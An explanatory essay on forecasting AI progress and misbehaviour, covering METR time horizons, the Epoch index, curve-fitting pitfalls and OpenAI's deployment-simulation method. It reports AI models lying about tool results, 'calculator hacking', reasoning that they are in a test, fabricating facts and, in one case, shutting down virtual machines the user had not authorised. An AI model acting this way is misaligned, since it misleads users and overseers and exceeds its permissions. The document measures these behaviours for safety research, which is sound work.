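A second regularity comes from benchmark results and doesn't depend on how long tasks take humans. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A statistical model jointly estimates each AI model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, so two models can be placed on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. Points on this scale don't correspond to hours or numbers of tasks.

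Epoch AI reported in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024, reaching roughly 15 points a year. A straight line fitted to the earlier years would not have predicted this acceleration, but the pace has been fairly steady since, and Epoch later estimated it at 14 points a year. In a separate analysis, Epoch found acceleration on three metrics, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Answers in these fields are easy to check automatically, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, and Epoch cautions that other abilities may not have sped up in the same way.

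Forecasters can convert the index into a horizon. Among the models METR has tested, each doubling of the 80% horizon went with about five index points, according to Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). At 14 points a year, the horizon doubles 2.8 times a year, or once every 130 days. This matches METR's figure for models since 2023, but the two figures aren't fully independent, because the five-point rule came from METR's own measurements of many of the same models.

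Two reports from November 2026 concern the pace within single companies. OpenAI's version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The change was larger at Anthropic, where scores on the company's version grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to a METR finding quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI assistance with research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check that explanation. Naam adds that Anthropic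 was partly catching up with its rivals, which would raise one company's rate without raising the industry's.

### How the forecasts have fared

Trend forecasts can be checked against later results, and on METR's own tasks the long-run trend has proved too slow. According to the January note, growth in the nine months after the paper was about sixfold, whereas a doubling every seven months would have given 2.4-fold growth. Kwa and colleagues had also found a doubling time of 143 days among models from 2024, which would have implied 3.8-fold growth, still too little but much closer. METR nevertheless described the growth over 2025 as consistent with historical trends, which is hard to reconcile with the seven-month figure.

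A single model's score is a weaker test of a trend. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 56 minutes in February 2025. From that starting point, the 207-day trend predicts 97 minutes for August, when OpenAI released GPT-5, and the 143-day trend predicts 124. METR measured about 137 minutes for GPT-5, which is closer to the faster trend, but the interval of 68 to 281 includes both predictions.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted the time horizon that AI models would reach on METR's tasks by the end of that year. The long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours, but she set her median at 24 because growth might have accelerated, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she already considered her forecast much too conservative.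 The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, though, so that result alone couldn't show how far ahead of her forecast progress was. In May METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so they couldn't settle whether 24 hours was too low.

Forecasters who expected the growth rate to keep rising have a mixed record. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, included a curve on which the 80% horizon reached four hours at the end of that year. After GPT-5 scored 25 minutes, a commenter in tdo's thread called this strong evidence against the curve. Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026, so the scenario was only a few months early on that milestone. But the scenario also predicted that by late 2026 models would complete tasks that take people months, well beyond anything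 METR had measured.

On work outside the test suite, extrapolation has erred in the other direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, estimates how often the company's agents completed real research tasks on their own. For tasks of two to four hours of human work, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. METR's formula turns these into rough horizons if every task sits at the (geometric) middle of its range:

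| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted slope | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is close to the pace on METR's tasks. The 80% horizon hardly changed, because the success rate rose proportionally more on the longer tasks (2.7-fold) than on the shorter ones (2-fold), which flattened the curve. The 80% figures are themselves extrapolations, since they lie far below the two ranges used here, but Naam also gets about 16 minutes for October after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He calculates that converting index scores into horizons gives a figure 33 times as long. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved, which could explain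 part of the change.

If the gap between test and use were constant, a forecaster could correct for it by delaying the forecast by a few doublings. At 80% success the gap appears to be widening, in which case no fixed delay would correct the forecast. At 50% the same data give much less reason for concern about the pace. The choice of success rate therefore matters a great deal here, although it made no difference to the trend on METR's tasks.

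METR updated its measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Epoch AI had a similar result when it tested six models on tasks from its own office. None of them, including the two that lead the Epoch index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

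All of these trends track capabilities, which developers try to increase with every release. A propensity, such as a model's tendency to deceive its users, can rise or fall with each new round of training, and a company that wants to predict next month's rate of deception has no long, steady series to extend.

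## The view that deployment should be simulated and the forecast checked

However, developers have records of what people asked their earlier models. In deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues use such records to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release.

### Replaying old conversations

Suppose that last month a user asked GPT-5.2 to plan a trip, corrected the dates, and then asked whether a museum would be open. To simulate the release of GPT-5.4, the researchers keep the conversation up to and including the museum question, and this part is called the prefix. They delete GPT-5.2's answer and everything after it, then have GPT-5.4 write a new answer. They repeat this for a large random sample of user messages, with every eligible message equally likely to be chosen.

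An automated audit then searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that the researchers don't yet track. The researchers add any it finds to their list and write a grader for each kind, which is a prompt telling another model how to judge whether an answer shows the behaviour. They don't change the graders after that. The share of answers that a grader flags is the forecast for that behaviour, which the developer can consider when deciding on the release.

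After the release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model. They check whether the audit missed an important kind of misbehaviour, whether each rate moved in the direction they had forecast, and how close the forecast rates were to the real ones.

The new model writes only one answer per conversation, so the simulation leaves out how users would have reacted to that answer. Preliminary experiments with several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

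Williams and colleagues write X → Y for a simulation in which model X answers prefixes from the deployment of model Y. So 5.4 → 5.2 means that GPT-5.4 answered conversations that users had held with GPT-5.2. For a behaviour c, the simulated rate is r_c(X → Y) and the rate in real use is r_c(X). Both are averages over prefixes h, which makes it easier to see what the forecast assumes:

r_c(X → Y) = Σ D_Y(h) · s_c(h)

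r_c(X) = Σ D_X(h) · q_c(h)

D_Y(h) and D_X(h) are the shares of prefix h in the old and new deployments. The chance that model X misbehaves after prefix h is s_c(h) in the simulation and q_c(h) in production. The forecast is certain to be right if users bring the same conversations to the new model as to the old one and the simulated model behaves as the released one does. A random sample of real conversations already has the right proportions, at least for last month's users, so this method doesn't require sorting requests into types and guessing their shares, as the earlier reweighting examples did.

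### The case for the method

Someone has to think of a failure before writing prompts for it in an ordinary safety test. A simulation can reveal failures nobody thought of, if they occur in the sample and the audit detects them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) adds that the company can increase coverage by paying for more computing, whereas more test suites need more people to write them. Real conversations also give a model fewer signs that it is being tested.

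The most distinctive advantage is that the forecast can be checked against real use and found wrong. A developer can check a forecast of 37 harassing replies per 100,000 this way, but not a 3% failure rate on adversarial prompts. Reynolds and others who want evidence for each step would object that the developer still has no proof, before release, that the simulation resembles deployment. But after several releases, the developer can use the size of its past errors to judge how far off the next forecast might be.

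OpenAI presents the method as a complement to adversarial testing. It doesn't expect simulations of this size to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

### The trial on four GPT-5 models

Williams and colleagues tested the method on the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from two weeks of GPT-5.4's deployment and about 200,000 from each of the other models. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, so the researchers could commit to a forecast before seeing the outcome only for GPT-5.4.

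They tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, extremism or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of deception or evasion, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking graded the last reply in each conversation before and after release.

Since the same graders produce the forecast and the outcome, the trial can't reveal their mistakes. If a grader misses half of all invented tool results in both measurements, the forecast can still look perfect. The researchers had validated the graders for earlier work, but the forecast is strictly for how often a grader raises a flag.

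The target condition is also narrower than ChatGPT use as a whole. The sample contains only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes business customers, developers using OpenAI's API, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One uses "challenging prompts", real requests on which earlier models misbehaved. OpenAI reports scores on these in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The other assumes that each behaviour will be as common as it was with the previous model.

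### Whether the rates went up or down

The challenging prompts cover nine of the behaviours. Over three launches, this gives 27 cases in which both methods forecast a direction.

| Cases | Number | Simulation right | Challenging prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate changed by at least 1.5x | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Rate changed by less | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All cases | 27 | 20 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 only | 9 | 7 | 7 |

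Williams and colleagues emphasise the result in the first row, 92% against 54%. This result is encouraging because developers care most about large changes, and the simulation missed only one. Across all 20 behaviours, including those without challenging prompts, the simulation got 84% of the large changes right.

Thirteen cases are not many, though, and three of the challenging prompts' six misses concern extremism. No model failed on any of the extremism prompts, so the scores were tied at zero, and the researchers counted each tie as a miss. A test that always returns zero is useless for forecasting, but without those three cases the simulation was right in nine cases out of ten and the challenging prompts in seven. On the launch whose outcome the researchers had not seen, the two methods did equally well over all nine behaviours, although the simulation was right about all four of the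 large changes and the challenging prompts about only two.

### Whether the forecast rates were close

Across 60 behaviour-launch pairs, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI puts the median multiplicative error at 1.5x, so if the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because some behaviours are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in 322 of every 100,000 replies and gave disallowed help with self-harm in fewer than four. Any method that ranks common behaviours above rare ones will show a high correlation. The correlation for GPT-5.4, calculated from the published rates, is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption that nothing changed. The median error is about 1.5x for both.

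The researchers' formal comparison gave the same answer. They scored each forecast rate p against the real rate θ by its average negative log-likelihood,

NLL = −[θ · log p + (1 − θ) · log(1 − p)],

which is lower the more probable the forecast made the observed counts. The simulation had the lower value for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average was slightly worse than that of assuming no change (p = 0.66). There is therefore no evidence that the simulation gave better rates overall.

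Williams and colleagues point out that GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many respects, which favours an assumption of no change. The simulation was closer than that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by at least 1.5x, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rate changed by less. But this division relies on the real change, which nobody knows before release. It also partly guarantees its own result, because assuming no change is bound to be nearly right when a rate has barely moved.

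A developer waiting to release GPT-5.4 could only have looked for behaviours whose forecast was far from the old rate. For eight of them, the two differed by at least 1.5x:

| Behaviour (per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
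| Reasoning that it is in a test | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first four forecasts are very good, and the one for lying about tools would have been a valuable warning. The fifth has the right direction but is further from the actual rate than the old rate was. The last three forecast a fall, but the rates rose. When the simulation indicated a large change, it was therefore right about the direction in five of eight cases and closer to the actual rate than the old rate was in four. Eight cases from one launch are too few to show how reliable these forecasts are, but they don't justify relying on them without knowing why the last three were wrong.

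The result also depends on the scoring rule. The researchers say they care mostly about multiplicative errors, but they used the likelihood for their tests because multiplicative error is awkward to test statistically. The likelihood gives much more weight to common behaviours. The forecast was too low by a factor of 3.5 for extremism and 2.5 for fabricated facts, but the error on fabricated facts adds about 40 times as much to the penalty. Without that category, the simulation would have had the better average score. OpenAI has since acknowledged that its grader for fabricated facts is less precise than others, which is a reason to doubt the category, but dropping it after seeing the result would be selecting evidence to favour the method.

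### How much the preregistration protects

Researchers who preregister a study publish their predictions and tests in advance, so that they can't adjust them to the results. Williams and colleagues filed forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the new forecasts were blind to the results, but they came too late to inform the release.

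After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes, both of which had favoured the simulation. A coding error had made the forecasts from challenging prompts worse than they should have been. The researchers had also entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look much worse. The published analysis corrects both mistakes.

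| Version of the forecasts | p against "no change" | p against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Filed before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised, outcomes not yet seen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The p-values come from a sign-flip test. If neither method were better, each behaviour's difference in score would be equally likely to favour either. The test therefore tries all 512 combinations of signs for the nine differences and counts how many produce an average at least as favourable to the simulation as the observed average. In the corrected analysis 24 did, giving a p-value of 24/512, or 0.047.

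This falls below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues warn against calling it confirmatory, because they corrected the inputs after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts made before the release did not beat either alternative at that threshold. To their credit, the researchers published the earlier versions beside the final one, so anyone can work this out. The mistyped rate alone explains why the average against "no change" went from favouring the simulation to slightly disfavouring it.

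The simulation's win over challenging prompts is also weak evidence that it forecasts well, because those prompts predict rates poorly. The researchers converted scores on the prompts into rates by fitting a line with two parameters to three earlier models, separately for each behaviour. GPT-5.4 failed on none of the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the line gave a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4. On the same nine behaviours, assuming no change in rates would have beaten the challenging prompts by almost as much as the simulation did. OpenAI chose the prompts for their difficulty and states in its system cards that error rates on them do not represent average traffic, so their poor predictions aren't really a fault.

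### Separating the two sources of error

A forecast can fail because users brought different conversations to the new model, or because the simulated model did not behave as the released one did. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran a further simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own deployment. With this 5.4 → 5.4 rate, the full error splits into two factors:

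r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first bracket measures prefix error, because the model and the simulator stay the same and only the prefixes change. The second measures environment error, because the model and the source of the conversations stay the same, but one rate comes from the simulator and the other from production. These errors can offset each other, so a forecast can look accurate even when both are large. For example, if older prefixes raise a rate by a factor of 1.6 and the simulator halves it, the forecast is 0.8 times the real rate.

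The researchers had expected changes in users' conversations to matter more than they did. For the behaviours with the largest errors, most of the error came from the environment. With a perfect simulator, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5x.

Calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search, shows how large the environment error could be. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, where it was the most common misbehaviour the researchers recorded, and it was the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT over the whole period. They found that an audit of a simulated deployment would have caught it before release. But the same method badly underestimated its rate in GPT-5.4, where they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, an error of 21x. Prefixes can account for a factor of at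 most about 2.5, so the simulator must have made the behaviour at least eight times rarer than it was in production.

Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating the simulated replies through a different software system from the one that serves ChatGPT. They have since fixed this, so later forecasts should be better if they are right. The small prefix error is also encouraging, but it comes from one launch of a model that people could use in much the same way as its predecessor. The researchers caution that it is not evidence about a model with very different abilities or tools. They also suggest drawing prefixes from the most recent weeks, since rates drift even while one model is in use.

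A developer can estimate the environment error before a release by simulating the old model on its own conversations and comparing the result with production. In the simulation, GPT-5.2 produced 37.6 harassing replies per 100,000, against 56.0 in real use. The forecast of 36.5 for GPT-5.4 was probably too low for the same reason. If the simulator understates both models equally, the corrected forecast is

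36.5 × (56.0 / 37.6) = 54.4,

which is much closer to the real rate of 63.4. The same correction would also have helped with hate and graphic violence. It would have made the forecasts for sexual content and non-violent wrongdoing worse, so the simulator evidently doesn't distort every model's behaviour by the same factor.

### What happened when OpenAI used it for releases

OpenAI began publishing such forecasts while it was still developing the method. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) described the pipeline as "still experimental" and warned of significant biases. For example, removing personal details from the conversations might lead the grader to flag fabricated facts where there were none.

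By July, OpenAI had changed how it interpreted the simulation results. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), each forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of that family, is the difference between two simulations. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 both answered prefixes from GPT-5.5's deployment, so any distortion that affects both models equally cancels out, as in the harassment example above. OpenAI expected disallowed sexual content to rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and disallowed replies about mental health to fall by about as much. It also expected the model to misrepresent finished work about 30% less often and to conceal uncertainty roughly 10% less often.

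Some of these changes may be chance. OpenAI counted a change as significant if its p-value was below 0.1 and did not correct for testing many behaviours. If it tested about 20, as in the trial, up to two would be expected to count as significant by chance even if the models were identical.

The simulator seems to have improved. When GPT-5.5 answered its own prefixes, the median error against production was 1.2x for disallowed content, and most of the error was consistent with sampling noise. For misaligned behaviour the median was 1.5x, and several errors were too large to be noise. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol contained no calculator hacking. Because of the earlier miss, this absence is weaker evidence than it would be for other behaviours, although the repaired software makes it more credible.

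The card does not compare OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what GPT-5.5 went on to do, which is the check that distinguishes this method from others. OpenAI had changed the pipeline too much since April for the comparison to be fair. The harassment figures suggest how large the changes were. In April OpenAI forecast that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies would break its harassment policy. In July it put the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.0086%, less than a sixth as high, but found no significant difference between the two models. Most of the drop must therefore come from changes in how OpenAI measured harassment.

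A developer has good reasons to fix a faulty simulator, but a forecast can be refuted only while the method of checking it stays the same. OpenAI could keep running the old graders and software alongside the new ones until it has checked the old forecasts. It has promised to prioritize such checks in future cards.

### Simulating agents that use tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model can use tools. A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task to read and edit files, run programs and contact other computers. Its next step depends on what the tools return, and the files and servers have changed since the original conversation. Recreating all of them as they were is often impossible. Connecting the unreleased model to live systems instead would be unsafe, because it could do the damage the test is meant to predict.

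Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model play the part of the tools. When the agent issues a command, this simulator writes the response that the real tool would probably have given. It has several aids:

- the original conversation, from which it can copy the result of an identical command or reproduce a network failure;
- the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container where it can run commands that need no outside access;
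- a database of past commands and responses from other conversations;
- read-only access to network services.

The original conversation is less helpful if the new agent takes a very different route from the old one.

The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. They used only tasks for which they had the complete state of the code. They showed a separate model the real continuation of a task and a simulated one, and asked it to pick the real one. If the two were indistinguishable, it should pick the simulated one half the time. It picked the simulated one in 11.6% of pairs without the aids and in 49.5% with all of them.

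This is a large improvement, but it depends on how good the judge is. The researchers had tuned the prompts of both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, with GPT-5.4 in both roles. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used that newer model as the judge, and the simulated version won only 42% of the time. The two tests also differ in other ways, so a better judge may not be the only reason for the decline.

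A simulated continuation can also look real but contain too much or too little misbehaviour. Resampling the same model tests this more directly. OpenAI reported that when GPT-5.4 repeated its own coding tasks with simulated tools, its rates of misaligned behaviour matched the real ones "just about, within error bars".

OpenAI has since used the method to compare models before wider use by its staff. It found GPT-5.5 slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4, almost entirely in minor ways. Serious cases, rated level 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, involve actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. They made up 0.01% for both models. GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5. In one real case, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. It could not find them, so it picked three others without asking and shut down the work running on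 them.

OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored GPT-5.6 Sol in real use by its staff, which is some evidence that the simulation works for agents. This test was less strict than the one on ChatGPT because some of the prefixes came from people already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the simulation drew partly on the kind of conversations it was meant to predict. For the later GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found roughly half as many serious flags as for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

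### What outsiders can check

Only OpenAI has the conversations behind the main results, so nobody else can repeat the trial as it stands. Second-hand accounts may also give readers too favourable a picture of it. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 92% against 54%, but mentions neither the failure to beat "no change" nor the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, welcomes the move from challenging prompts to ordinary traffic because he cares little that a determined user can extract a hateful statement, as long as hateful replies are rare in practice. That view is reasonable for hateful statements, but not for a failure so harmful that a single case matters.

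Outsiders can run the same procedure on public conversations. WildChat contains about a million chats from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting researchers publish the transcripts. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these chats. Forecasts from WildChat had an average error of 2.44x against production, compared with 1.75x for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent conversations. The researchers also used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given respect, and were right 63.9% of the time.

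That is surprisingly good for chats two or three years old. In a companion study of five models, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking about as often on WildChat as in its real deployment. Old conversations can therefore reveal a failure that did not exist when people wrote them.

The errors on individual behaviours can still be large. Sheahan and Carroll's forecasts fell within about a factor of 11 of the real rates 95% of the time, and their correlation with those rates was 0.65. Forecasts were worst for six behaviours involving longer tasks and tools, such as lying about tools. By one measure, errors on these six were about 37 times as large as on the rest. WildChat has few conversations of this sort. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two messages from the user, and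 in 3% the user only said hello.

Outside evaluators are also at a disadvantage because they can't read the model's reasoning. For Williams and colleagues' three models, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error on misaligned behaviour from 2.5x to 3.1x, a difference that could be due to chance. For concealed uncertainty, however, Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled. It is often impossible to tell from the answer alone that the model had doubts.

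Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. They used GPT-5.4 to grade each model's replies to 10,000 prompts, flagging any behaviour it judged misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long, elaborate scenarios to provoke serious misconduct. The two methods ranked those eleven models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.97).

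The agreement between the WildChat and Petri results could mean that everyday chats reveal how a model would behave when the stakes are high. A more cautious explanation, offered by Sheahan and Carroll, is that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as invented facts or excessive compliance. They don't know which is right. The agreement also doesn't show that WildChat predicts real failure rates for the other companies' models, since that would require those companies to measure their own production traffic and publish the results.

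## Whether a fitted curve holds beyond the data

A deployment simulation starts from past conversations. No such record exists for tasks longer than any that models have attempted, so forecasters have to rely on the shape of a fitted curve. METR's time horizons involve two curves, one fitted to each model's success rates and one fitted to the horizons of successive models. Either curve can fit the measurements well and still be wrong outside their range.

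METR's 228 tasks take humans from about a second to more than 20 hours, and none takes longer than 30 hours. In a March 2026 note, METR examined how much its horizons depend on analysis choices. The main example was Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon of 12 hours was the longest at the time and therefore the closest to the length of the longest tasks.

### How failures on easy tasks lengthen a horizon

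Results on every task affect both the horizon and the slope of METR's logistic curve. For very short tasks the curve predicts almost certain success, but models occasionally fail even those. The fitting procedure penalises such surprises heavily. If the curve predicts 99.9% success on some easy tasks and the model succeeds on 90%, the average penalty per attempt is

−[0.9 · ln(0.999) + 0.1 · ln(0.001)] = 0.69

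The penalty for a prediction of 95% would be only 0.35, so a flatter curve may fit best overall, even if it matches the longer tasks less well.

Flattening the curve also changes the horizons. Suppose that a model succeeds on 70% of four-hour tasks and that the fitted curve passes through that point:

| Slope | 80% horizon | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 hours 20 minutes | 9 hours 20 minutes |
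| 0.6 | 1 hour 38 minutes | 16 hours 25 minutes |

The flatter curve gives a shorter 80% horizon but a much longer 50% horizon. Results on tasks of 50 or 100 hours would show how quickly the success rate declines, but the suite has no such tasks.

As a test, METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. This made the model's record strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. No other model's 50% horizon fell substantially, probably because the others' horizons were further from the lengths of the suite's longest tasks.

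The published estimates show a similar flattening. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its figures from METR's data file, the 50% horizon rose from 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, while the 80% horizon rose only from 66 to 70 minutes. Some of the apparent jump at 50% may therefore come from Opus 4.6's failures on easy tasks.

Until March, a mistake in METR's software made all the curves slightly too flat. The software used regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme estimates, and in this case it penalised steep slopes. This raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models and lowered those of the weakest, which made the trend line too steep. The effect was modest. METR cut some recent horizons by 20%, which is about a third of a doubling.

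### Testing the curves on tasks left out of the fit

METR also tried eleven other ways of relating success to task length. One capped the chance of success at 99.5% to allow for occasional slips, and several used curves that approach certainty more slowly. Others, such as a rolling average over tasks of similar length, assumed no formula. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods differed by about 1.5x in the 50% horizon and 2x in the 80% horizon. Most of them gave a shorter 50% horizon than METR's own method.

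METR compared the methods with leave-one-family-out testing on the suite's roughly 80 families of similar tasks. For each model and family, it fitted the curve without that model's results on that family, predicted those results, and measured the error. It then averaged the errors over all the families. Leaving out one task at a time would have been too easy a test, because the curve would still have been fitted to the model's results on near-identical tasks.

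The best predictions came from a logistic curve with the same slope for every model. Estimating a separate slope for each one, as METR does for its published figures, apparently adds more noise than information. With a common slope, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is a little over 8 hours instead of 12.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, confirmed that a common slope predicts better on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. They then replaced the assumed straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve shared by all the models, which improved the estimated accuracy on all 12 measures. The new curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in this range are about equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours,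 although both are tenfold increases.

A forecaster who had only tasks of up to two minutes would have seen no sign of this flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for the roughly straight relationship to continue for tasks longer than the current ones, and think the curve could again become unusually flat or steep.

Leave-one-family-out testing can't show whether a fitted curve holds beyond 30 hours, because two curves that agree up to that length and diverge afterwards get the same score. Leaving out the family with the longest tasks does test a short extrapolation, but METR averages the result with those of about 80 other families, most of them well inside the range of task lengths. A harder test would leave out every task above four hours and predict the results on those tasks from the rest. The longest tasks would then be about seven times as long as any used in the fit, a slightly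 bigger step than from 30 hours to a working month. Passing that test would make a forecast for month-long tasks more believable, though the curve could still change shape after 30 hours.

### Public tasks and uncertain task lengths

The choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. METR has published 34 of its 228 tasks, and when it used only the private ones, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%. The drop came mainly from excluding a few public machine-learning research tasks. On four of these, Opus 4.5 had succeeded 0% to 50% of the time, and Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% to 100% of the time.

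Training on the public tasks could explain such a jump, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. Opus 4.6 is also good at similar optimisation problems outside these tasks. METR suspects that the result shows how far a few tasks can move a horizon. It considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction, and its confidence intervals already include this uncertainty.

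The intervals don't allow for errors in the human times. METR estimates that 80% of individual people's times are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of its researchers' guesses are within a factor of 4. The tasks that look longest are disproportionately ones whose length METR overestimated, so a model that completes them gets too much credit.

Nobody can remove this noise from the data, but METR could add more and see what happened. This is the idea behind SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Let λ be the amount of added noise as a multiple of the noise already present. METR created 200 noisier versions of the data at each level of λ, calculated the horizon H for each version, and fitted the curve

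H(λ) = H(0) · exp(γλ)

where γ measures how quickly added noise lengthens the horizon. Setting λ to −1 then gives an estimate of the horizon without any noise. For Opus 4.6, the fitted curve implies that doubling the noise would lengthen the 50% horizon by about 57%. Removing the noise should shorten it by the same factor, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes.

METR treats this figure as very uncertain. When it added about as much noise as the data already contained, 95% of the simulated results lay between no change and a 150% increase. Dividing 12 hours by 1 and by 2.5 gives 12 and 4.8 hours, so the right correction could be anything from nothing to a 60% cut. METR also had to assume the size and form of the existing noise. Because METR can add noise but not remove it, SIMEX must itself extrapolate beyond the data, from results with added noise to the result with the existing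 noise removed.

A cruder check gives a smaller correction. When METR capped every task length at eight hours, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10% to 15%. Some of these horizons stayed above eight hours, so large overestimates of how long the longest tasks take can't be the main reason the models' horizons are long.

With SIMEX, four curves gave Opus 4.6 a horizon between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes on all the tasks, and between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes on the private ones. The private-task estimates are less than half of the published 12 hours and close to the lower end of METR's interval, 5.3 hours. The true horizon could still be longer than 12 hours, but most plausible corrections would shorten the published estimate.

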